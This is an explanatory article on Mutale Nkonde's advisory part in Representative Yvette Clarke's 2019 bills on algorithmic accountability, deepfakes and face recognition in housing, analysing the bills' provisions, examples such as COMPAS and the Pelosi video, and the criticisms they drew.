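# Mutale Nkonde's role in the Algorithmic Accountability Act and related bills by Yvette Clarke

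## What part did Mutale Nkonde play in drafting the bills?

The Algorithmic Accountability Act is a proposed United States law on automated decision systems, which are computational processes that make decisions about people or help a human make them. It would require large companies to carry out impact assessments of their own systems, covering design, data, benefits and risks, including discrimination. Representative Yvette Clarke, a Democrat from Brooklyn, New York, introduced it in the House of Representatives in April 2019, and Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker introduced a companion bill in the Senate. Clarke introduced two related bills later that year. The DEEPFAKES Accountability Act dealt with video, audio and images made or altered by software so that people appear to say or do things they did not. The No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act dealt with landlords' use of face recognition.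 None of the 2019 bills became law.

Mutale Nkonde, a journalist and researcher who works on race and technology, advised Clarke's office while it drafted the bills. She comes from Zambia, grew up in the United Kingdom and took a master's degree in American studies at Columbia University. She later founded AI for the People, a nonprofit that works on race and AI policy. Clarke has served in the House since 2007 and has chaired the Congressional Black Caucus since January 2025.

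Only a member can introduce a House bill, but members seldom write one alone. Outside experts bring a problem or a proposal to the member's office. Staff work it into a plan, usually with the help of lawyers in the House's Office of the Legislative Counsel, who put it into statutory language. The member introduces the bill as its sponsor, other members sign on as cosponsors, and the House refers it to a committee, where most bills go no further. ProPublica's *H.R.6580* (2022) shows that Clarke introduced a later version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act on February 3, 2022, that the Energy and Commerce Committee received it the same day and a subcommittee the day after, and that 38 Democrats cosponsored it. Congress publishes the names of sponsors and cosponsors but keeps no comparable public list of the outsiders who advised them, so evidence of Nkonde's part in the drafting has to come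 from elsewhere.

### How Nkonde came to the 2019 bill

Nkonde met Clarke while working with Google's external affairs team in New York as a liaison for the nonprofit Black Girls CODE, according to the witness biography that the US Congress published when Nkonde testified to a House subcommittee in March 2022. In 2018 she left Google for Data & Society, a New York research institute, to study how algorithmic systems affect Black people. From there she approached Clarke, who was also her own representative, and told her that systems for sorting résumés, deciding bail and recognising faces were biased against Black people. She then began working with Clarke's team on drafting the 2019 Act.

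She explained the mechanism behind that bias in 2020 on With a Side of Knowledge, a podcast from the University of Notre Dame. Developers train these systems on past data, which past policy shaped. An algorithm that scores criminal defendants may receive a defendant's zip code but not their race. The zip code can stand in for race because redlining, the old practice of steering home loans and investment away from Black neighbourhoods, separated Black and white families so thoroughly. Under stop-and-frisk, New York police stopped Black and brown men, most of them innocent by her account. A system that learns from the arrest records will send officers back to the same streets, where they will detect more crime than in places nobody patrols.

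Several well-publicised failures strengthened the argument in Washington. MIT Technology Review's *Congress wants to protect you from biased algorithms, deepfakes, and other bad AI* (2019) listed three from the preceding year as background to the bill: an internal Amazon hiring tool that penalised female candidates, commercial face recognition that was much less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men, and a Facebook system that probably skewed housing and job advertisements regardless of the audience the advertiser chose. Nkonde told the magazine that the bill was the first product of many months of discussion among legislators, researchers and other experts.

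During her Data & Society fellowship she also founded the Dorothy Vaughan Tech Symposium, a series of Capitol Hill briefings named after a Black mathematician who worked at NASA, according to Data & Society's *Mutale Nkonde*. She told MIT Technology Review that only "three or four members" understood the proposals, and that the plan was to educate others and bring them on as cosponsors. Her next project, at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, was to be an ethnographic study of how congressional staff learn about AI policy. She told the podcast that she gave it up because her team could not get the access it needed, and she turned to studying disinformation aimed at Black voters.

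### The evidence on her title and contribution

Nkonde's earliest account of her role, which is also the most modest, appears in *A Case for Critical Public Interest Technologists* (2019), an essay that Data & Society published nine days after the bill's introduction. She wrote that she had joined "a team in briefing" Clarke's office on face recognition, bail prediction and candidate screening, and that Clarke became the House sponsor "in part thanks to these conversations". She was claiming to have helped persuade Clarke to sponsor the bill, not to have written it. A member can sponsor a text that began in another office, and this one had a Senate version from the start, which Wyden introduced for himself and Booker, according to the Congressional Record (2019) for April 10. Later that year, TP Insights' *Black Lawmakers are in the Fight to Regulate Tech (Part II)* likewise described Nkonde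 as working with Clarke "to introduce its House counterpart".

Later descriptions go further. They include London Speaker Bureau's biography *Mutale Nkonde*, from about 2020; a November 2023 article in the business magazine Worth; and Trellis' conference biography *Mutale Nkonde*, from about 2024. The table lists them alongside the earlier ones, including Data & Society's page for a talk she gave in 2019.

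| Date | Source | Kind of source | Description of Nkonde's role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2019 | Nkonde | Her own essay | Joined "a team in briefing" Clarke's office |
| April 2019 | MIT Technology Review | News article | "involved in the process" |
| 2019 | Data & Society | Biography from the institute that hosted her | "senior tech policy advisor"; "part of the team" |
| 2020 | With a Side of Knowledge | Host's question in an interview | "senior tech policy advisor"; "on the team" |
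| About 2020 | London Speaker Bureau | Agency biography | "tech policy expert"; "legislative lead" |
| March 2022 | US Congress | Witness biography | "AI Policy advisor"; worked with Clarke's team on the drafting |
| November 2023 | Worth | Article by a personal friend | "collaborated with" Clarke to draft the Act |
| About 2024 | Trellis | Conference biography | "lead advocate" for the bill's introduction |

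Four of these eight descriptions are biographies written to introduce her, and a fifth is her own essay. Organisations that host a speaker or a witness usually print what the person sends them, so the eight are not independent sources. MIT Technology Review's probably relies on her least, though even its reporter was interviewing her. Worth's writer disclosed the friendship. The descriptions are fairly consistent in making her part of a team, as do Data & Society, the podcast host and Stanford PACS's *Mutale Nkonde*, a biography from her fellowship at Stanford University. "Lead advocate" need not contradict that, since the person who pushes hardest for a bill may write none of it. "Legislative lead" is harder to reconcile with the rest, because it sounds like a job on the congressional staff.

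Sources also disagree about when she started. The 2022 witness biography dates her work alongside Clarke from 2015, while Data & Society's talk page says she has advised Clarke since 2016. OHCHR's *Mutale Nkonde*, a biography for a United Nations human rights event, puts the start of her advocacy in 2017, and HOPE Global Forums' *Mutale Nkonde* says she first advised Congress in 2019. Some of these dates can be reconciled. She may well have met Clarke in 2015, talked with the office about technology on and off, and taken up the bill only after she joined Data & Society in 2018. The witness biography, which is the most detailed account, gives roughly that sequence, and her work on the 2019 Act most likely dates from 2018.

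The available payroll evidence suggests that Nkonde was not on Clarke's paid staff. LegiStorm's *Rep. Yvette Clarke (D-New York, 9th)*, a compilation of official salary data, lists 20 people whom the office paid between July and September 2019, including David Dorfman, the legislative director and general counsel, and Christopher Cox, a legislative assistant. Nkonde is not among them. The quarter began almost three months after the bill's introduction, so the list cannot show who was on the payroll during the drafting, and unpaid advisers would not appear in any quarter. It does overlap with the months when, according to her 2022 biography, she continued working with Clarke's team as a Harvard fellow. Data & Society's note on her April 2019 essay called her a fellow of the institute and a policy adviser "currently working with" Clarke's office. This evidence is consistent with her being an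 outside adviser who held a research fellowship, and it does not support calling her paid staff. "Senior tech policy advisor" is best read as a description of her work, since no House record establishes it as a post she held.

Clarke's own statements give little information about Nkonde's part in the drafting. When Clarke welcomed the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the Office of Congresswoman Yvette Clarke quoted her as "an author of the Algorithmic Accountability Act", which allows for other authors but names none. The Office of Congresswoman Yvette Clarke (2025) does name Nkonde in its release on the 2025 version. The release lists AI for the People among six endorsing organisations and quotes Nkonde in support of the bill, alongside representatives of Color Of Change and the Consumer Federation of America, but attributes no part of the text to her. Nkonde has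 not always claimed a role either. *AI for the People Remarks on AI Liability*, her written remarks to a 2023 Senate forum on AI, recommends the Act's impact assessments as a model for other laws and names Clarke and Booker as the people to consult, but does not mention any work of her own on the Act.

No particular clause can be traced to her. The idea she stresses most, the impact assessment, had several sources. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) in Washington had previously urged Congress to require "Algorithmic Fairness Assessments" before anyone adopted automated decision tools, according to its *Lawmakers Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act* (2019). The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since May 2018, already required some organisations to carry out a "data protection impact assessment", and the Senate bill's official title used the same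 term. Nkonde herself mentioned the European regulation when she explained the thinking behind the Act on the podcast. She may have argued for the idea in Clarke's office, even decisively, without originating it. Settling that would take drafts, emails or testimony from the staff who handled the text.

A separate claim, that AI for the People supported the drafting, is unlikely given the dates. Trellis dates the organisation's start to March 2020, eleven months after Clarke introduced the bill, and adds that Nkonde built it around advocacy she had already been doing in Congress. Council on Foundations' *Mutale Nkonde* places her work on all three bills "prior to starting AI for the People", and London Speaker Bureau gives the same order of events. However, HOPE Global Forums says the nonprofit led the advocacy in 2019, and Oxford Internet Institute's *Mutale Nkonde*, a profile from her fellowship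 there, says it "launched by leading the advocacy" for the bill. The nonprofit may have existed informally during 2019, but the notes on her April 2019 essay and in that month's MIT Technology Review article identify her only through Data & Society. The simplest reading is that she did the work as a fellow and the organisation later included it in its own history.

### What Nkonde wanted from the bills

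When the Act was introduced, Nkonde told MIT Technology Review that it was part of a larger strategy, "a multipronged attack", and that a bill on disinformation and deepfakes was likely to follow. She expected the effort to lead eventually to a new federal office or agency for advanced technologies. She thought the proposals would move towards the political centre as members of Congress learned what the bills contained and signed on, until regulating the industry became "a no-brainer".

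She later described a more immediate goal, telling TP Insights that the Act was far from the strongest plan for fixing racism in technology, "but it puts race in the conversation", and that its main use was to signal a future item on the agenda. In the 2020 podcast she said the acts on algorithms and deepfakes "sought to start a conversation". Some bills, she said, are introduced to pass, typically when one party controls both chambers and the president is willing to sign. In 2019 Democrats held only the House, but her team went ahead because it wanted to put the idea of impact assessment before Congress and the public.

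She also wanted the law to make companies test a system for its effects on groups such as Black people, women, Native people, people with disabilities and sexual minorities. If the tests showed harm, the companies would have to prove to a federal agency that they were fixing it. She compared this to the work of the Food and Drug Administration. She argued for it on commercial grounds too, saying the United States could build a reputation for safer and fairer technology while keeping its lead over China. The bill was therefore both a message and a plan for regulation, so her two accounts of its purpose are closer than they first seem. She may have hoped for a law in the long run while expecting only attention from the 116th Congress.

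Nkonde judged the Act "incredibly successful" at getting attention. She said people were writing opinion pieces in The New York Times about how terrible the bill was, which pleased her team because it meant that they were talking about it. At least one piece in that newspaper was friendlier than she remembered. In *The Legislation That Targets the Racist Impacts of Tech*, Kaminski and Selbst (2019) called the bill "a good start" but worried that it might be too weak to hold technology companies accountable. Andrew Selbst was a legal scholar at Data & Society, where Nkonde was a fellow.

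## What would the 2019 Algorithmic Accountability Act have required?

The bill would have instructed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, to write rules requiring large companies to study their riskier automated decision systems and deal with the problems they found. Clarke's House version and the Senate version had the same text. Much of it defines whom and what the rules could cover, and the FTC would have decided most other details.

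### Which companies and systems the bill covered

The bill's definition of an automated decision system covers only systems that affect consumers, whether they use machine learning or ordinary statistics. "Consumer" means any individual, including a job applicant, so a spreadsheet formula that ranks applicants for a recruiter would count.

The bill would have covered any company under the FTC's authority that met one of four tests. A company qualified if its gross receipts averaged more than $50 million a year over three years, or if it held personal information on more than one million people or one million devices. It also qualified if a business that met either of those tests owned or controlled it, so a large firm could not avoid the bill by moving its algorithms into a small subsidiary. The bill also covered data brokers of any size, meaning companies that collect information about people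 who are not their customers or employees in order to sell it or share access to it. It did not cover banks, because the FTC has no authority over them in this area. Wyden named home mortgages in his introductory speech, but the bill would have applied only to lenders that are not banks.

A company would have to assess only its high-risk systems. Any one of these features makes a system high-risk:

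- It poses a significant risk to the privacy or security of personal information, or a significant risk of contributing to inaccurate, unfair, biased or discriminatory decisions.
- It evaluates people extensively, for instance by predicting their work performance, health or behaviour, and so makes or supports decisions that change their legal rights or otherwise affect them significantly.
- It involves information about a significant number of people's race, religion, health, gender, sexual orientation, arrests or similar matters.
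- It systematically monitors a large public place.
- It meets any further criterion that the FTC sets.

In *An Examination of the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019*, Mark MacCarthy (2019), who taught at Georgetown University, judged the bill's definitions broad enough to include ad targeting, search engines, face recognition and fraud detection. MacCarthy also expected them to cover the software that social media platforms use to find hate speech and terrorist material, since a platform may bar a user based on what the software finds.

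### What a company would have had to do

The bill would have required an impact assessment to cover at least four things. The company would describe the system's design, training, data and purpose in detail. It would weigh the system's benefits against its costs, considering factors such as how long the company keeps personal information and whether people can see, correct or object to the results. It would assess the risks to privacy and security, and the risk of inaccurate, unfair, biased or discriminatory decisions. Finally, it would list the measures it planned to take to reduce those risks.

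The bill would have given the FTC two years to write the rules. Companies would then have had to assess each new high-risk system before using it, and each existing one as often as the FTC thought necessary. They would have had to consult outside auditors and technology experts "if reasonably possible", and to "reasonably address in a timely manner" the results of each assessment. Companies could decide at their "sole discretion" whether to publish the assessments. The bill would not have required them to reveal their source code or explain how an algorithm reached its results.

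The bill would have required a separate data protection impact assessment for high-risk information systems, which collect, store, use or share personal information but do not necessarily make decisions about people. A large customer database is one example. This assessment would have covered only how well the system protects privacy and security, not whether it discriminates.

A company that broke the rules would have committed an unfair or deceptive practice under the FTC's governing statute, and the FTC could have taken action against it using its existing powers. State attorneys general could also have sued on behalf of their residents. The bill gave individuals no right to sue. It left state law intact, so states could have imposed stricter requirements.

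The sponsors described the duty to act more strongly than they had drafted it. *Wyden, Booker, Clarke Introduce Bill Requiring Companies To Target Bias* (2019), a press release from Senator Ron Wyden's office, lists a requirement to "correct any issues" that companies discover, and Wyden used similar words in the Congressional Record. The bill's wording, "reasonably address," is looser, and the FTC would have had to decide whether it meant fully repairing a system, partly repairing it, or having a good reason to leave it alone.

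### A worked hiring example

A hypothetical firm with average annual receipts of $60 million plans to use software that scores job applicants and passes the highest scorers to a recruiter. In a trial on past applications, the software passes 30% of applicants from one racial group and 18% from another.

The bill would cover the firm because of its receipts, however little data it holds. The software is an automated decision system even though the recruiter makes the final choice. It is high-risk because it predicts work performance and a rejection significantly affects the applicant. The gap in pass rates also suggests a significant risk of discriminatory decisions, which would be enough by itself to make the software high-risk. The firm would therefore have to complete an assessment before using the software on real applicants. The assessment would cover the training data, the benefits to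 the firm of faster screening, how the software might disadvantage the group with the lower pass rate, and what the firm will do about that.

The gap is harder to judge, because the bill sets no numerical limit on disparity and does not define fairness, bias or discrimination. A gap of 12 percentage points would not in itself break the Act, nor would narrowing it to two points guarantee compliance. Employment law has a rule of thumb, contained in federal hiring guidelines since 1978, that a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Here the lower rate is 60% of the higher one. To meet the 80% rule, it would have to rise from 18% to 24%, so that 240 of every 1,000 applicants in that group passed instead of 180.

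MacCarthy expected the FTC to borrow disparate impact analysis, which companies already used to check their legal risk. The firm would ask whether the software disproportionately affects a protected group, whether it serves a valid purpose, and whether an alternative would serve that purpose with less of an effect. In his Brookings Institution paper *Fairness in algorithmic decision making*, MacCarthy called the search for alternatives the most essential step. If the firm found that its training data contained too few people from the group with the lower pass rate, and correcting this produced pass rates of 27% and 23% with equally good hires, it could hardly call keeping the original software reasonable.

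When no such repair exists, the firm could adjust the scores to bring the two rates closer, but MacCarthy warned that this reduces accuracy and may itself lead to a discrimination claim. Or it could drop the software, as Amazon did with its hiring tool after fixing some causes of bias against women and failing to fix others. The FTC might also have been much stricter than the text requires. MacCarthy thought that if advertisements for high-paying jobs reached mostly men, the FTC could lawfully insist that women have about the same chance of seeing them.

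Having done all this, the firm could file the assessment away without showing it to anyone.

### How the text compares with Nkonde's description

Nkonde's idea of companies reporting to an "FDA-type body", as she put it on With a Side of Knowledge, went further than the 2019 bill. The Food and Drug Administration reviews a company's evidence that a new drug is safe and effective, and the company may not sell the drug without its approval. Under the bill, a company would test its own system, judge the result and start using the system without having to report to the FTC or get approval. Her comparison in Worth with the FDA's safety evaluations holds only in that the bill and the FDA both require testing before use.

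The FTC might have narrowed the difference. MacCarthy thought that once it wrote its rules, it would very likely demand the results of assessments, and perhaps the studies themselves. *Ask the experts* (Mantica, 2022) explains that the 2022 version made reports to the FTC compulsory. The sponsors never planned an approval system, and they later counted its absence in the bill's favour. The *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023 Summary*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, contrasts the bill with proposals for "entirely new agencies" and "burdensome licensing regimes". In 2019, Nkonde had treated a new agency as a later goal, so her FDA comparison probably describes what she hoped the law would become.

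The bill would have required companies to look for bias and discrimination, but it did not name the groups whose treatment Nkonde wanted companies to test. It listed sensitive data, including race, gender and health, only to identify high-risk systems.

### The Broward County risk scores

Nkonde's main example of the harm the Act should prevent was COMPAS, a risk score used in Broward County, Florida. The company Northpointe sold it as a prediction of whether a defendant would commit another crime. For *Machine Bias*, published by the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in 2013 and 2014 and checked who faced new charges within two years. Nkonde's account differs from theirs in several details.

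| Nkonde's account | The original report |
| --- | --- |
| The article came out in 2017 | It came out on May 23, 2016 |
| The score decided parole | Broward judges received it when deciding on release before trial; Wisconsin used it at stages up to parole |
| "In every case", Black defendants did worse on parole than similar white defendants | Black defendants were more likely to receive higher scores; the reporters did not study parole decisions |
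| Zip code was an input | The score drew on 137 questions; race was not one, and the article does not mention zip codes |
| 30 states used the algorithm | The article gives no such count, but lists nine states where judges saw risk scores of some kind at sentencing |

Her central point still holds after these corrections. Among people who did not reoffend, the score wrongly labelled 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, it labelled 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk, compared with 28.0% of Black defendants. Black defendants were still 45% more likely to receive a higher score after the reporters adjusted for criminal history, later reoffending, age and gender. Northpointe's co-founder Tim Brennan told them it was difficult to build a score without items that can correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness.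 Nkonde described the same effect when she talked about zip codes. The evidence on what happened to defendants is weaker. Higher scores were associated with slightly longer jail stays before trial, but Angwin and colleagues pointed out that poverty could explain this, since poorer people struggle to pay bond.

Northpointe disputed the analysis, and the same data also support a more favourable reading of its product. In ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, 63% of Black defendants with higher scores reoffended, as did 59% of white defendants with higher scores, so a high score meant roughly the same thing for both groups. The two findings are compatible because the groups' recorded reoffending rates differed, at about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, calculated from ProPublica's counts. When those rates differ, an imperfect score whose warnings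 are equally reliable for both groups cannot also make both kinds of mistake equally often for each group. The recorded rates come from arrests, which on Nkonde's argument depend partly on where the police patrol. A company assessing COMPAS under the 2019 bill could have chosen either measure of fairness, unless the FTC's rules specified which to use.

The Act would have applied to this case only through the vendor, Northpointe, because it covered companies. In Broward, a sheriff's office bought the scores and judges used them, so neither would have been covered, even though Wyden told the Senate that algorithms helped determine who was "sent to jail". Northpointe would probably have been covered through its owner, Constellation Software, a Toronto conglomerate with receipts far above the $50 million threshold. The FTC could then have required Northpointe to study its score for racial bias,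 but neither the county nor the defendants would have had a right to see the study.

### The main criticisms and the replies to them

Andrew Selbst first reacted on Twitter, calling the bill a "Great first step" and what it required "new, exciting & incredibly necessary", according to MIT Technology Review. Days later his institute, Data & Society, also welcomed the bill in *Accountable Algorithmic Futures* (2019), which disclosed that Nkonde was a colleague of its authors and had briefed Clarke. *Accountable Algorithmic Futures* compared the bill to the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, which also set a few baseline requirements for impact assessments and left the details to a specialised body. It asked who would decide when outside consultation was "reasonably possible", and warned that companies free to choose how they comply often turn a rule into a meaningless checklist.

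The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, objected to the bill's focus on algorithms. New (2019) argued in *How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act* that a risky decision deserves the same scrutiny whether a person or a program makes it, and that singling out algorithms would stigmatise them and discourage useful ones. The best reply is that people often cannot tell when an algorithm has excluded them. Booker's example in the press release was "houses that you never know are for sale". A company can also test a program on thousands of past cases before using it, which it cannot do with a new recruiter. New's worry is still partly justified, because a firm could avoid paying for an assessment by going back to human judgment that nobody tests.

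New also thought the high-risk tests covered harmless uses of data, such as a clothing shop recording its customers' gender to plan its floor space. The bill's text supports him, because one test depends on the kind of data, not on how the company uses it. The FTC could have kept the paperwork short in such cases, but the bill expressly let it only add high-risk criteria, not remove them. His complaint that companies cannot repeat an assessment for every minor software update is easier to answer, because the FTC would have set the timetable for existing systems and could have defined when an update made a system new.

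New pointed out that small firms' decisions can do as much harm to the person affected as large firms' decisions. The bill partly addresses this by covering data brokers and any company with data on a million people. The usual reason for exempting the rest is cost, which MacCarthy suggested reducing by having the developers of these systems supply an analysis with the product. New preferred voluntary assessments, with companies that had done them properly getting perhaps 30 or 60 days to fix a harmful system before the FTC took action. MacCarthy doubted that companies would do enough unless required to, because courts had grown sceptical of disparate impact claims and so firms had less to fear from them. He cited software that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It ranked patients by their past health costs, and Black patients had received less care than equally sick white patients.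 Black patients made up 17.7% of those it recommended, compared with 46.5% under an unbiased algorithm. Routine statistical tests would have exposed the problem, but the developer had not run them.

Critics who otherwise disagreed wanted more openness. New wanted companies to publish their assessments with trade secrets removed, so that groups such as Consumer Reports could explain them to the public. According to MacCarthy's summary of their May 2019 New York Times article, Kaminski and Selbst suggested an FTC report that could inform the public without exposing trade secrets or helping people to game the systems. They also asked for more public input, stronger enforcement and a clearer statement that algorithmic bias is illegal. MacCarthy replied that such improvements "might be the enemy of the good", given the bill's slim chances in Congress. That is an argument about tactics, and a better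 defence of secrecy is that companies may examine themselves more honestly when they need not publish the results.

Selbst's later article, *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), makes that defence harder to accept. He argues that assessments should make developers consider harms early and create records that policymakers can learn from. He expected the profit motive and the fear of liability to weaken that early consideration, but thought the records could be useful even if companies complied imperfectly. Policymakers cannot learn from records that stay inside the company, so on his argument the lack of any report to the FTC was a serious flaw.

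In the press release, Clarke said that algorithms "shouldn't have an exemption from our anti-discrimination laws". MacCarthy replied that they had no exemption, and that the government had just charged Facebook under the Fair Housing Act over its advertising system. He thought the bill would be most useful where the law was unclear, for example when a bank's website shows its best credit card offers only to people who look like good risks. Even then, the FTC's limited authority over banks would have been an obstacle. He suggested that Congress could instead amend each discrimination law to require assessments and make companies send them to the public and to the agency that enforces that law. The invented hiring firm would then have had to send its 30% and 18% pass rates to the federal employment regulator, which could already judge them by the 80% rule.

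## What did the bills on deepfakes and on face recognition in housing propose?

Clarke's other two bills of 2019 were the DEEPFAKES Accountability Act, which would have required people to label deceptive recordings of others, and the No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act, which would have banned landlords in some federally funded housing from using face recognition. Neither bill relied on impact assessments.

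### What the deepfakes bill required

Clarke introduced the deepfakes bill, H.R. 3230, on June 12, 2019. That month, she argued in The Hill that Americans deserve to know when someone has altered a video. She reintroduced the bill two years later. The text of that version, U.S. Congress' *DEEP FAKES Accountability Act* (2021), is a good guide to the original because it matches the 2019 wording quoted in early analyses by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and by Lipkowitz (2020), a law student, in *Manipulated Reality, Menaced Democracy*.

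The bill covers a recording only if the false speech or conduct in it depends substantially on technical means, not on an impersonator's skill, and a reasonable person would be likely to believe it. The recording must also tend to cause harm, which includes embarrassment and misrepresentation, and the person shown must not have consented. The bill's term for such a recording is an "advanced technological false personation record", but a separate clause provides that "advanced" does not narrow the meaning, so the maker need not have used AI.

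Anyone who makes a deepfake for the internet would have to label it. A video would need an embedded digital watermark. If it has sound, it would also need a spoken statement that it has been altered and a caption along the bottom for its whole length. A photograph would need the caption. An audio clip would need a spoken statement at the start and, if it runs past two minutes, another in each later two-minute period. Companies that expect people to use their software to make deepfakes would have to include a way to add these labels.

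The exceptions include parody that no reasonable person would mistake for reality, recordings of real people without substantial digital changes, and recordings that federal officials make for public safety or national security. A maker who breaks the rules could owe a civil penalty of up to $150,000 per recording. Prison, for up to five years, is possible only if the maker knowingly leaves out or removes the labels in one of these situations:

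- The recording is sexual, and the maker intends to humiliate or harass the person shown.
- The maker intends to cause violence or conflict, or to interfere in an election or other official proceeding, and the recording poses a credible threat of doing so.
- The maker is committing fraud, false personation or identity theft.
- The maker is a foreign power or its agent, trying to influence American politics.

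The person shown could also sue the maker for actual losses or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. The fixed sum would be $50,000 for a perceptible harm or a tangible risk of one, $100,000 if the recording shows extreme or outrageous conduct, and $150,000 for a sexual recording meant to humiliate.

### Nkonde's account of its making

Nkonde told With a Side of Knowledge that her team wanted a more applied successor to the Algorithmic Accountability Act before the 2020 election, covering how manipulated recordings affect women and girls. The team worked with Danielle Citron and Mary Anne Franks, law professors who had studied revenge porn. Nkonde said software could now produce pornographic images of a stranger from one picture and 15 seconds of their voice. The team's worst fears for the election were a fake of the president declaring war or of the Democratic nominee in a terrible scandal.

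The Columbia Journalism Review also described her as an adviser on the bill. According to CJR's *Legislation aimed at stopping deepfakes is a bad idea* (2019), she explained that legislators had considered it too difficult to repeal Section 230, the law that shields platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post, and chose to amend identity theft law instead. One section of the bill does extend the federal identity fraud statute to deepfakes, although the labelling duty is a new provision. The bill also reflects the concern for women by reserving the highest fixed damages for sexual fakes and giving every US Attorney's office a coordinator to take reports of them.

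Citron and Franks were unimpressed by the resulting bill. About six weeks after its introduction, Axios' *A shaky first pass at criminalizing deepfakes* (2019) reported that the two were helping an unnamed House member draft a different bill, on digital impersonation generally. Citron argued that disclosure would not contain a fast-spreading fake. Franks said that proposals focused on politics would not protect the women whom deepfake pornography harms most. Nkonde may still be right that they worked with her team, since they could have advised the office and still disliked the bill.

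### The Pelosi video as a test

In May 2019 a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, spread on social media. Someone had slowed it down and changed its pitch so that she seemed to slur her words. It drew more than 2.5 million hits on Facebook, according to *Clarke introduces bill to combat high-tech altered videos* (Frost, 2019), and many commenters thought Pelosi looked drunk. Nkonde said it was not a deepfake, because its maker had used none of the relevant technical processes. The media scholars Joan Donovan and Britt Paris called it a "cheapfake", which MIT's *Slowing down footage* describes as a manipulation made with ordinary editing software.

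The bill would probably have covered the Pelosi video anyway. The video's maker used software rather than an impersonator, and making her seem drunk could damage her reputation. Many viewers believed the video, though CJR thought the manipulation was obvious. Whether it showed something she did not do is less clear, because she had spoken every word. But she had not slurred the words, and all the harm came from the slurring, so a court could reasonably treat the slurring as false conduct.

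The maker's best defence would have been the exception for real recordings without substantial digital changes. That defence is weak, because slowing a clip alters every second of it, and here the slowing created the whole false impression. The exception also removes only the duty to add a caption and a spoken statement, so the bill, read literally, would still have required a watermark.

The maker would therefore have risked a civil penalty, and Pelosi could have sued for at least $50,000. A prison sentence would have been much less likely, because humiliation was a ground for prosecution only when the recording was sexual. Prosecutors would have needed to prove something else, such as an attempt at election interference that posed a credible threat. Facebook would have owed nothing, because the bill regulated makers, not platforms.

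### The main objections

EFF pointed out that people who make malicious fakes are the least likely to label them, especially if they live abroad. Lipkowitz, who supported the bill, conceded that watermarks are easy to remove and that makers are extremely difficult to trace. The bill would punish people who remove labels, but the authorities would have to trace them too.

If the maker of a recording can't be found or brought to court, the bill lets the victim sue the recording itself. A judge could then declare that the recording was probably false and lacked the required labels, and could order its producer to give up any profits. The declaration might help a candidate answer a forged confession if it came before election day, but it would not require any website to take the recording down.

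Lipkowitz defended the bill by saying it would make clear to honest makers what the law allows and give victims a remedy in the rare cases where someone identifies the culprit. Clarke later made a broader argument, telling ABC News that the bill would set a baseline "so we can discern who is intending to harm us". If honest makers label their fakes, a missing label becomes a sign of bad intent, which helps investigators who already know a recording is fake. But it could mislead ordinary viewers, who might learn to trust any recording without a label.

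Labels help least with sexual fakes. Citron told Axios that "people won't see the watermark," and a humiliating image can do harm even when viewers know it is false. A maker who labelled a sexual fake correctly would have complied with the bill, so the victim could not have sued under it. This is a serious flaw in a bill that Nkonde's team meant to protect women and girls, though victims could still have used other laws.

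The free speech objections concern the bill's breadth. Because embarrassment counts as harm, someone who posted a convincing fake clip of a friend dancing badly, without the friend's consent, would have to add a watermark, a caption and a spoken warning. EFF noted that the bill did not specify who had to prove that a work was parody, which could discourage people from making parodies. EFF also objected to criminal penalties for intent to "humiliate", which the bill does not define, although the 2021 text limits that ground to sexual recordings.

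The bill offers makers some protection. They could ask the Attorney General whether a planned work was legal and expect an answer within 30 days, or seek a waiver if the rules would impede speech that the First Amendment protects. But the president appoints the Attorney General, so a satirist of the president would be asking the president's appointee for permission.

Lipkowitz complained instead that the bill did not cover Americans who spread misleading depictions of politicians. That seems mistaken, because the part of the bill about election interference applies to anyone, and Clarke told the press she was targeting "both foreign and domestic players".

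### Did the bill push platforms to label fakes?

Nkonde counted the bill as a success even though it did not pass. In 2020 she told With a Side of Knowledge that her team had wanted social media companies to adopt labelling systems, and that Facebook and YouTube were taking up those proposals. She said this showed how the threat of regulation could change an industry's behaviour.

She gave no evidence of the cause, and the timing suggests other pressures mattered at least as much. *Manipulated Nancy Pelosi video may be a sign of things to come* (Ferran, Gallagher and Parkinson, 2019) reported that platforms were already responding to the Pelosi video by May 24, nearly three weeks before Clarke introduced the bill. YouTube removed the video, according to The Globe Post (2019). Facebook left it up but showed it to fewer people and added a disclaimer, which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg,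 later admitted had taken too long. At a hearing the day after the bill's introduction, House Intelligence Committee chair Adam Schiff urged platforms to adopt policies before the 2020 election. Citron suggested letting platforms keep their protection from lawsuits only if they followed reasonable practices. That proposal threatened them more directly than Clarke's bill, which imposed no duties on them.

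The platforms' rules in early 2020 also differed from the bill. Twitter, which Nkonde did not name, planned to start labelling manipulated media on March 5, according to Fortune (2020). Facebook told the magazine that it would remove an edited video only if its maker had used more advanced technology, so the slowed video of Pelosi would probably have stayed up. Clarke's bill may have added to the pressure on these companies, but the evidence does not show that the bill caused them to change their rules.

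### Later versions and the turn to removal

The 2019 bill had 28 cosponsors, all Democrats. LegiScan's *DEEP FAKES Accountability Act* (2019) lists the bill's last action as a referral to the House subcommittee on crime on June 28, 2019. Clarke reintroduced it as H.R. 2395 on April 8, 2021, with 23 cosponsors. The last committee date in BillTrack50's *DEEP FAKES Accountability Act* (2021) is October 19, 2021, and the bill died when that Congress ended in January 2023.

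Clarke and one cosponsor, Glenn Ivey of Maryland, introduced the third version, H.R. 5586, on September 20, 2023, after AI image generators had become widely available. U.S. Congress' *DEEPFAKES Accountability Act* (2023) would replace the watermark with "content provenance" technology, which usually means data attached to a file that records where it came from and how people have changed it. Videos would also need a link or icon showing that AI had altered or created them.

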